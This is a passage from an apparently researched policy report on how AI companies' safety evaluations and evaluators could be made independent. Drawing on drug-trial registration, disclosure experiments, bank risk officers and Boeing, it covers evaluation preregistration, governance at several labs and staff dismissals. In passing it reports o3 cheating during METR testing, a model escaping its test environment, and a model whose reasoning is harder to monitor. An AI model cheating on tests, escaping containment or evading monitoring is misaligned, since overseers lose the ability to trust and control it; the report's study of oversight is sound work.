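A fall this large would be very unlikely by chance. Kaplan and Irvin also found signs of the proposed mechanism. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose a main outcome afterwards, they could have announced a success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether the 12 included the two that succeeded on their main outcome. That is very close to the earlier rate.

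The researchers considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments, which are harder to beat than a placebo, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Companies might have withdrawn their support, but 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or free drugs.

The choice of outcomes changed, but this cannot explain most of the fall in successes. Roughly 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, measured something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can often improve without preventing illness. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still fell from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

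Better medical care is a more serious alternative explanation. Several of the early successes were real discoveries, such as anticoagulants for people with an irregular heartbeat and treatment for high blood pressure in older people. Once doctors adopt such treatments, the next drug has to help patients who are already doing better. Kaplan and Irvin concede that this could account for some of the trend. They also note that outside researchers initiated most of the earlier trials, whereas the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones.

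Another problem is that the last of the earlier trials appeared in 1996 and the first of the later ones in 2000, so any change in those four years could have contributed. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so researchers could not have registered them there at the start, though they did so before publication.

Registration therefore probably explains part of the fall, mainly because so many of the later trials had a favorable secondary result that researchers could not present as the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot establish a cause.

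### Switched outcomes and missing results

Registration makes it visible when researchers switch a trial's main outcome, but does not prevent it. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* combined earlier surveys and found that the registered and published main outcomes differed in a median of 31% of trials, with the middle half of the surveys between 17% and 45%. More recent work suggests little improvement. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* put the figure at 33.4% and found that trials with a changed outcome reported larger effects, as one would expect if some researchers were choosing the outcome that looked best.

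Many changes may be careless or harmless, though. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that researchers switched outcomes in 23 of 101 trials and never disclosed it in their articles. Reviewers could judge the effect of the switch in 16 cases, and it favoured a statistically significant result in six. Late registration was a bigger weakness, affecting 49 of the 101 trials. It offers much less protection because researchers may already have seen some of the data.

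Missing results also remain common. In March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose trials, over 3,000 in total, appeared to lack required results. It found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials it analysed, though the law firm King & Spalding points out that the agency did not say which years it examined.

The FDA seldom goes further than a warning. By April it had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October.

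Even a weakly enforced law seems to help. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials of one class of diabetes drugs. Researchers had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered, but for only 177 of the other 687. Some of this gap may have other causes, such as larger companies being behind the covered trials.

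### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure is easier to adopt than registration because it requires only a sentence about who paid for the research. Its main weakness is that readers do not know how much to discount the findings. Sunita Sah told the National Academies workshop that readers would need to know roughly how far the money had shifted the conclusion. Without that information, they ignore the disclosure or react to it erratically.

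Disclosing a conflict of interest can also change the advice itself. In one experiment by Sah and the economist George Loewenstein, 97 pairs of people played an online game in which an adviser helped a partner guess the number of dots on a grid. The partner saw only a small part of the grid and earned more for an accurate guess, but the adviser earned more if the guess was too high (Medical Xpress, 2014). Advisers who had to disclose this conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict*. They may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate.

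The effect reversed when advisers could avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found that a disclosure rule led these advisers to turn down the conflicted payment so that they could report having no conflict. This suggests that disclosure would work better on an outside AI evaluator deciding whether to hold a company's shares than on an employee, who can hardly refuse a salary.

The effect of disclosing a conflict of interest also depends on professional norms. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) asked ordinary people to act as advisers. Disclosure tended to increase their bias when they gave financial advice, where they thought self-interest was normal, and to reduce it when they gave medical advice. It typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, who often learn to put clients first. Sah argues that disclosure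 reminds people of whatever norm they already hold. A disclosure rule might therefore help at an AI company where staff see caution as part of the job, but it could do harm where they see their job as getting the model released.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow bad advice. In another experiment, advisers earned a reward only if their partner chose the worse of two lotteries. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that 52% of partners followed the bad advice when the adviser kept the conflict secret, but 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Partners who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about costing the adviser money. In a follow-up, 84% followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when a third party did.

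Someone reading a company's safety report in private probably feels less of this social pressure. But disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. Sah and her colleagues showed about 450 men a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery and mentioned knowing more about it, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when the surgeon did not. An AI company that says it tested its own model because it knows the model best could likewise seem more expert to readers.

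### Registering an AI evaluation in advance

To work for AI, registration would also have to set a minimum amount of testing effort, not only the test itself. An AI company testing for a dangerous ability usually hopes to find nothing, and it can get that result by not looking very hard. Drug companies usually hope to find an effect, so they are tempted instead to search through many outcomes until one looks good.

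Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model can break into a business's computer network without human help. It might register the following plan, in which all the numbers are invented:

| Item | What the company commits to | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version it intends to release, with a new test after any major change | Testing a weaker version |
| Test | 20 simulated networks, chosen in advance | Dropping the networks that the model beat |
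| Threshold | Breaking into five or more counts as dangerous | Moving the pass mark after seeing the score |
| Effort | 60 attempts per network, with named tools, further training and safeguards off | Stopping before the model succeeds |
| Runs | The first full run decides the result, and the company reports any others | Repeating the test until the model passes |
| Failed attempts | Repeat any attempt that crashes or that the model refuses | Treating a refusal as an inability |
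| Publication | Within 30 days of the last attempt, or on release if that is sooner | Delaying or withholding a bad result |

The number of attempts has a large effect. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular network on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

Ten attempts would reveal the ability only 40% of the time, but 60 attempts would reveal it 95% of the time. A company that did not commit to a number of attempts could stop after ten and truthfully report that it had seen no break-ins.

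Fixing the number of runs matters for a similar reason. If a model has a 30% chance of beating each network with all 60 attempts, it will beat six on average, which fails the safety test. But in about 24% of runs, it will beat four or fewer by luck and pass. If the company can run the whole test five times and report the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 74%.

Researchers have begun to propose parts of such a plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the developers of a test publicly registered its scope, intended claims and methods before building it. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand and how they will handle refusals. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) adds that setting a threshold in advance forces a company to face the trade-off between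 blocking safe models and releasing dangerous ones.

The publication deadline would have to be much shorter than in medicine. A company that releases a major model about every 110 days would release about three more before a 12-month deadline expired.

### Secret tests and changing models

A developer can train an AI model on a published test, whereas publishing a trial's protocol does not make the drug perform better. Some tests also contain dangerous information. The company could instead publish a hash of the test file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An outsider with permission to see the test could later confirm that it matched the hash.

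The fingerprint also needs a trustworthy date. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a fingerprint, but the researchers recorded when they froze the plan in their own private repository. Readers can check that a copy is genuine but can't verify the date. A company could also prepare ten plans, publish a fingerprint of each and later reveal only the one its model passed. An independent register would have to show how many plans the company had filed and what became of each.

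Researchers can handle frequent changes to a model more easily, because they can commit to testing whichever version comes next. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that did this. After trying their method on 14 existing models, the researchers registered the data, settings, exclusions and thresholds in March 2026. They then applied the plan to six models released later, treating the first as the decisive test.

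That approach works well for outsiders, who cannot test a model that does not yet exist. A developer has early versions of its own model for months and could tune it until it passes. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for writing personalised content, offers a partial answer. The study limited the number of changes allowed, kept every failed attempt and did not reuse a test as fresh evidence once it had been seen.

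Companies would still need to investigate things they had not planned to test. METR noticed o3 cheating while testing for something else, and a rule against reporting unplanned findings would have made the evaluation worse. Medical researchers can report unexpected results if they label them as such, and AI evaluators could do the same.

Secret testing is harder to detect in AI than in medicine. A drug trial needs an ethics committee's approval and often hundreds of patients, so outsiders are likely to know about it. An AI company can run an evaluation overnight, dislike the result, change the test and register the new version the next morning. Only someone with access to the company's records could tell.

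Many major medical journals also began refusing to publish unregistered trials in the years after 2001. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI journals and conferences should require registration too, which they did not at the time. But a company can publish a safety report on its own website, where no journal editor can reject it.

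## Who should safety teams answer to, and who should control their pay and jobs?

Safety teams should probably take their findings directly to a board committee that can stop a release. The same committee should have to agree before anyone dismisses the teams' leaders, cuts their pay or breaks up their teams. Research managers could still direct the daily work. OpenAI has a committee that can stop a release, but the company's chief executive appoints the group that judges each finding, and its published rules do not protect evaluators' jobs. Evidence from banks favours independent risk staff but does not prove that independence makes a firm safer.

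### How a finding travels through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company reviews a model's risks before launch. Staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. The group also reviews a Safeguards Report on the planned protections.

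The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The same person appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so a member who kept objecting to launches could lose the seat within a year without anyone having to give a reason. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

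OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. It later became an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

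An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general went further by letting the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The committee now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and the foundation owns 26% of the business, so it gains when the company's value rises. Kolter has less of a conflict of interest because he serves only on the foundation's board.

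The committee can demand reports, but it gets much of its information from the executives it oversees. OpenAI has promised the committee regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, which partly addresses Caputo's complaint that the chief executive controls the board's sources of information. That contact would be more useful if executives had to leave the room for part of each meeting, as bankers did under the Global Settlement.

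The chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, and therefore on what counts as a pass. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under it, executives and the advisory group may propose changes, the legal department runs the process, and the committee receives important changes "for oversight".

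In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the Critical level. But it announced a rewrite only in August 2026, after finding that its next model, Astra, might already have reached that level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had good reasons to revise rules that mostly dated from 2023, but the people who wanted to release Astra could redefine the requirements it had to meet.

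### The July 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

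By August, an evaluator reported to the lead for a particular risk, who reported to Jain, then Glaese, then presumably Chen and Altman. None of these people works mainly in sales, and a shared manager may help safety staff get the models and chips they need. But research leaders also want new models released, and rivals' launches put pressure on research teams as well as sales teams.

The reorganisation kept the formal route to the advisory group but changed who assesses the evaluators' work and who settles their disputes with other researchers. Evaluators probably think about those people more often than about a board committee.

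Accounts differ on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, but on either account, different leads are now responsible for different risks. The Next Web argues that no single team oversees all the risks any more, though it also gives the opposing argument that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

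### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic makes one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for its scaling policy. Under the October 2024 version, the officer had to approve decisions to train or release models, ensure the policy had enough resources, and tell the board about serious breaches. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough for the company to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, and the evidence and internal feedback behind it, with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

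Giving directors the underlying evidence is a strength because they can see where staff disagreed. The choice of officer is a weakness. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He had the standing to stop a launch, which a junior officer might lack, but he was responsible for the research that produced the models and had a large financial stake in their success.

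The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main check on its executives. It has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Since the share sale of November 2026, the founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include electing the other three directors. New investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, whether they want faster or slower releases.

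The trust could in theory stop a launch by replacing directors until a majority was willing to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but that is a slow and drastic way to deal with one model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for launch decisions to go to the board. He called the trust "a gamble of sorts" on the character of its members. The founders helped choose the first members.

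In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Under its 2024 rules, changes to the scaling policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust, so unless that procedure had changed, both bodies had a chance to object. They may have agreed with the decision. Either way, a board majority chosen by people with no shares does not guarantee a more cautious policy.

Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body, because it belongs to Google. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required internal councils to approve the plan for handling a dangerous ability, including an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg and a Responsibility and Safety Council led by two other executives. These councils give safety staff access to senior people, but those people are part of management. DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and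 the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

### Caputo's independent agency inside a company

Caputo takes the US Federal Reserve as one of his models. The Fed funds itself from interest on government securities, so Congress cannot easily cut off its money. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms and a president can remove them only for a stated cause, which stops a new president from replacing them all at once. Caputo fears that a president with direct control would overstimulate the economy before every election. A chief executive facing a product launch is similarly tempted to favour the short term.

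Under Caputo's model, OpenAI's board would ratify appointments to the advisory group and the evaluation team. Members would be protected from removal, have separate funding for their work, and report directly to the board. Longer terms would also help, since he complains that yearly rotation leaves the advisory group with little institutional memory.

A rule against dismissing evaluators without cause would not have prevented any of OpenAI's changes of July 2026, because a company can move people, split their team or give them a new subject without dismissing anyone. The board would need to approve reorganisations as well. Evaluators also need the newest models and thousands of chips, so the pot of money is of little use if executives decide that no chips are free that month. Given the Superalignment team's experience, the promise should specify computing power and a schedule for providing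 it.

Caputo concedes that his plan would slow decisions and divert money from useful products. He also notes that American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies, partly because they weaken the executive. He thinks this objection is weaker for AI companies because their commercial aims may conflict with the public's, whereas a president is at least supposed to serve the public. He still considers government regulation necessary.

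### Internal audit

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes the less ambitious step of creating an internal audit team that reports to the board. The team would check whether evaluators had enough time, whether the advisory group saw the full results and whether executives kept to the published rules. It would not normally test models itself. Employees could also take concerns to it.

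An audit team would give the board a second source of information, which OpenAI's committee needs. Auditors could compare an evaluator's original notes with the report the directors received and see whether anyone had softened it, but they would usually do so after the launch. Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits, that an audit team adds friction, and that its value depends on its members' ability.

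The two proposals complement each other. Caputo's would protect the people who produce findings, and Schuett's would check what happened to the findings afterwards. If a company would accept only one, Schuett's audit is cheaper and easier to start, but it would do less to protect an evaluator who expects a bad performance review.

### Pay and shares

Banks have an established rule that staff who control risk should be paid independently of the business areas they oversee. The Financial Stability Forum, a group of financial regulators, recommended this in 2009. If AI companies followed the same rule, evaluators' bonuses would not depend on launch dates, revenue or the opinion of anyone responsible for the model. The committee could set the most senior evaluators' pay and review the other evaluators' pay once a year for signs of retaliation.

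Shares are a bigger problem than bonuses, and a rule about bonuses doesn't address them. If news of a delay cut the share price by 5%, an evaluator with a salary of $300,000 and $3 million in company shares would lose $150,000, or half a year's salary.

A company could pay evaluators in cash, matching what other researchers earn, and buy back the shares they already hold at a price fixed before testing starts, so that the result doesn't affect what they receive. This would be expensive, and evaluators might resent missing out on future gains. Star analysts left Wall Street when the Global Settlement cut off their share of investment banking revenue, and AI researchers have at least as many other offers. As a compromise, the company could apply the rule only to the few people who write or vote on the final assessment.

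The settlement banks had to score their lead analysts on accuracy, and scoring evaluators the same way would work for some predictions. For example, a company could check six months later whether users had found an ability that its evaluators missed. It should not reward evaluators for the number of dangers they report, since that would encourage false alarms.

### A dangerous finding a week before launch

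Suppose that a week before a model's planned release, an evaluator discovers that the model, working alone, found and exploited unknown security flaws in 3 of 20 well-protected systems. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

The evaluator tells the risk lead, who reasonably wants to repeat the test in case the result was a fluke. The repeat test takes until Wednesday. The lead and the head of safety then decide how the Capabilities Report will describe the result. They might put it on the first page, or in a list of observations with a note that the model failed on 17 systems.

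On Thursday the advisory group has to decide whether three systems are "many", and whether test systems count as real ones. The framework calls for "holistic judgment", so the group could decide either way in good faith. It could also ask for a deeper investigation, which might take weeks. There is an urgent procedure for risks that develop quickly, but it speeds up only the group's review.

On Friday the decision reaches the chief executive. An executive determined to launch could do so without breaking the rule on Critical models, by agreeing that three is not many and that the safeguards for a High model are enough. If a rival had already released a similar model with weaker safeguards, the framework would also allow OpenAI to lower its own, provided it announced the change, stayed more protective than the rival and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

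The Safety and Security Committee could still stop the launch over the weekend, but only if it heard about the finding, understood why three systems might matter, and trusted the evaluator's reading over the chief executive's.

Under Caputo's model, the same people could make many of the same mistakes, but they would have less to fear from passing on bad news:

| Stage | Under OpenAI's 2025 rules | Under Caputo's model |
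|---|---|---|
| Risk lead and head of safety | **Delay** by repeating the test; **reinterpretation** in the written report | The same risks, but neither can lose their job for reporting the finding |
| Advisory group | **Reinterpretation** of "many"; **delay** for more tests | The same choices, by members whom the chief executive cannot replace alone |
| Chief executive | **Overruling** by accepting the risk or deciding without the group | Can still favour launch, but the board already has the finding |
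| Board or its committee | **Delay** if it hears too late; **overruling** of either side | More time to act, but it can still side with the chief executive |

The number of people who handle a finding makes a difference. If each has an 80% chance of passing it on undistorted, and four people or groups stand between the evaluator and the committee, it arrives intact with probability

$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%$$

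With only two people in the way, the figure is 64%. These numbers are invented, and the real chances would not be independent, because people under the same boss have the same reason to soften the report. A separate route to the board is therefore more valuable than another layer of review under the same executive.

Neither structure deals well with uncertainty. OpenAI first suspected in early August 2026 that Astra might be Critical and reached that conclusion only on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, but the evaluator in the example has seven days. A rule that automatically delays a launch whenever the advisory group asks for more evidence might therefore achieve more than any change to the reporting line. The 2025 framework lets the chief executive decide without waiting.

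A reporting line also helps only if someone has noticed a problem to report. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped its test environment in the Hugging Face incident. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### Risk officers at banks

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 offers a test of whether powerful internal risk staff reduce losses. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, and if its board had an experienced and active risk committee.

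During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and higher returns on assets the next year.

A bank may choose a strong risk officer because it is already cautious, in which case giving a reckless bank the same officer would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each bank with itself at different times, which removes any difference between banks that stays constant. This method cannot rule out the effect of a change in a bank's attitude to risk. If a new chief executive both cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer, the officer will seem to have caused the improvement.

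The selection could also work in the other direction, because a bank that plans to take more risk has more reason to hire a strong risk officer. That would make such officers look less effective than they are. This possibility makes the results somewhat more convincing, though nobody knows which kind of selection was stronger.

The score combines several things, so it cannot show whether the reporting line itself matters. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested this directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profits during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. More conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly did not help. The same selection problem applies, because a board that wants to hear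 from its risk officer is probably more careful in other ways.

Even if the officers caused the whole difference, the result may not apply well to AI. Bank risk officers had decades of data on loans that went bad. A safety evaluator often judges an ability that no earlier model had, so the chief executive can more easily call the evidence speculative. In the bank research, the officer's pay contributed to the score because it signalled the officer's standing. That reasoning does suit AI companies, where an evaluator paid in cash should still earn enough for other executives to take the job seriously.

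### Boeing's certifiers

Boeing's experience is a warning about giving staff formal authority while their careers depend on the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some Boeing engineers check on its behalf whether aircraft meet safety rules. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing's managers selected these engineers and the company paid them. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

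A congressional investigation later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these engineers. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not establish that pressure made anyone approve an unsafe part, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to reply. Still, many of these engineers perceived pressure or worried about reporting it even though they had a legal duty to the regulator, which no AI company's evaluators have under the published frameworks.

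Congress responded in 2020 by making it unlawful for Boeing's managers to interfere with this work. Boeing also changed whom the engineers reported to. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference, but that ordinary managers could still retaliate through the engineers' salaries and the rankings that decide whom to lay off first. An AI company that gave evaluators access to the board but left their performance reviews with research managers would have the same weakness.

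### The OpenAI board crisis

Proposals to have safety staff report to the board assume that the board can act. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear legal authority to dismiss CEO Sam Altman, and its members did not answer to investors. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

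Staff did more than anyone to reverse Altman's dismissal. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed. Many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's silence may have mattered just as much, but the episode is still a strong example of how staff shares weaken a board.

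The crisis is an imperfect test of safety powers. A later independent review concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about AI safety. Removing a popular chief executive also provokes far more resistance than delaying a model. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 without any public revolt, though management had apparently agreed to the delay.

Caputo writes that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left between the old board's replacement and October 2024. He cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who argues that internal teams will be swept away unless the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Tallarita doubts that even structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's can control the profit motive.

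Anthropic's founders now hold enough votes to resist a shareholder revolt, but they cannot use those votes to stop employees from resigning. If the trust's directors ever dismissed a founder to prevent a launch, they might face opposition from the largest shareholders and the same threat of resignations that defeated OpenAI's board.

A board in that position needs evidence it can show people. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they gave staff a short accusation with very little to support it, and staff sided with Altman, whom they knew. Directors who could show the original text of a written finding by the company's own evaluators would have a much better chance of persuading the rest of the company to accept a delay.

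## What may safety staff publish or say, and what protects them?

Safety staff at AI companies can generally publish only what their employer approves. American law protects them mainly when they report a serious danger or lawbreaking to the government or to their own managers. It gives them very little protection if they tell a journalist, the public or an outside evaluator. A right to publish could protect some of these disclosures without exposing dangerous information, but no leading AI company appears to offer one.

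### How a finding becomes public

An employee's finding usually reaches the public in a research paper or a system card. Researchers draft the paper and colleagues check the science. Managers then decide whether to release it, often with advice from lawyers and communications staff, and may delay it, cut parts of it or block it. Researchers can at least withdraw their names from a version they consider misleading.

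A system card gives evaluators less control because the company writes it. An evaluator who thinks the text plays down a result can object, but usually has no separate article in which to report it properly. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing a model. However, it may redact or summarise this material to protect intellectual property or safety, and it decides what to withhold on those grounds.

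In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis. It also reported that, in at least three cases, managers had asked researchers not to portray Google's technology negatively.

Google DeepMind later tightened its own controls on publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former research scientists, that papers on generative AI now faced tougher vetting and that "strategic" ones had to wait six months. One scientist said the company would not release a paper that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. A paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT reportedly went unpublished because it might have looked hostile. A person close to DeepMind said the company does publish research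 on security weaknesses, after giving the affected companies a chance to fix them. Google said its changes preserved researchers' ability to publish.

OpenAI's staff have described similar pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of highly capable AI. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. Brundage said the limits on publishing had become too much for him. His account is the more persuasive because he had helped write OpenAI's publication policies and thought some limits were reasonable.

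### Dangerous details, trade secrets and embarrassment

A company can fairly withhold instructions for making a weapon, details of a security flaw it has not yet fixed, and a training method that cost a lot to develop.

One way to recognise a reputational cut is to ask whether the company would still make it if the finding made the company look good. Removing weapon instructions passes this test, because they are dangerous whether the model's safeguards worked or failed. DeepMind's six-month wait could also pass, if the company applies it to good and bad results alike. Refusing to publish unfavourable comparisons with rivals would clearly fail.

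It is harder to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or commercial reasons when both favor withholding it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. That reason may be sincere, but the policy also keeps useful methods from competitors.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the safety finding concerned the effect of a trade secret. Safety staff partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to see whether it is planning something it shouldn't. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported concerns that a secret technique behind Astra could make this harder. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), OpenAI's own report on Astra says the model is harder to monitor. So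 a company can disclose that kind of danger without publishing how its product is made.

### Non-disparagement agreements and the "right to warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI could also discourage staff from speaking after they left. In May of that year, Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement forbade them to reveal that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not know that some former employees had a large financial reason to keep quiet, which made their silence misleading.

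Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from their promise not to criticise OpenAI, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited OpenAI for the change but warned that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*).

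Hilton was one of the 13 people who signed the open letter of June 2024, known as the "right to warn" letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about broke no law. They asked companies for four commitments:

1. Do not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away earned shares.
2. Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an expert independent organisation.
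3. Let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth commitment is the most contentious because it lets an employee judge when the other processes have failed. An employee who judges wrongly could publish something dangerous. The signatories partly answered this objection by accepting that, once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, staff should use it first.

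Companies have since adopted parts of the list. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy on raising concerns. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as breaches of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. Subject experts and senior leaders review safety concerns, which may then go to the Safety and Security Committee.

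These deadlines are useful, and so is the later check, since a manager can wait for attention to fade before punishing someone. But senior leaders are still among the reviewers, and although the policy covers raising a concern, it gives no one a right to publish it. And because the policy only bars punishment for speaking up, a company can get around it by giving a different reason for the punishment.

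### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees centred on that kind of disagreement about reasons. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation and, with other companies, on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

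The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

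The three employees report different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. They said Balesni had coordinated his work with executives and board members, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

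Wang had permission to use the executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not, and the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own. She accidentally opened a sensitive one and told the executive within minutes.

In the letter, they also deny that any of them leaked the story about Astra to The Information, and say the leak harmed their work on an agreement between companies. They had heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but could not respond because OpenAI had never raised this with them.

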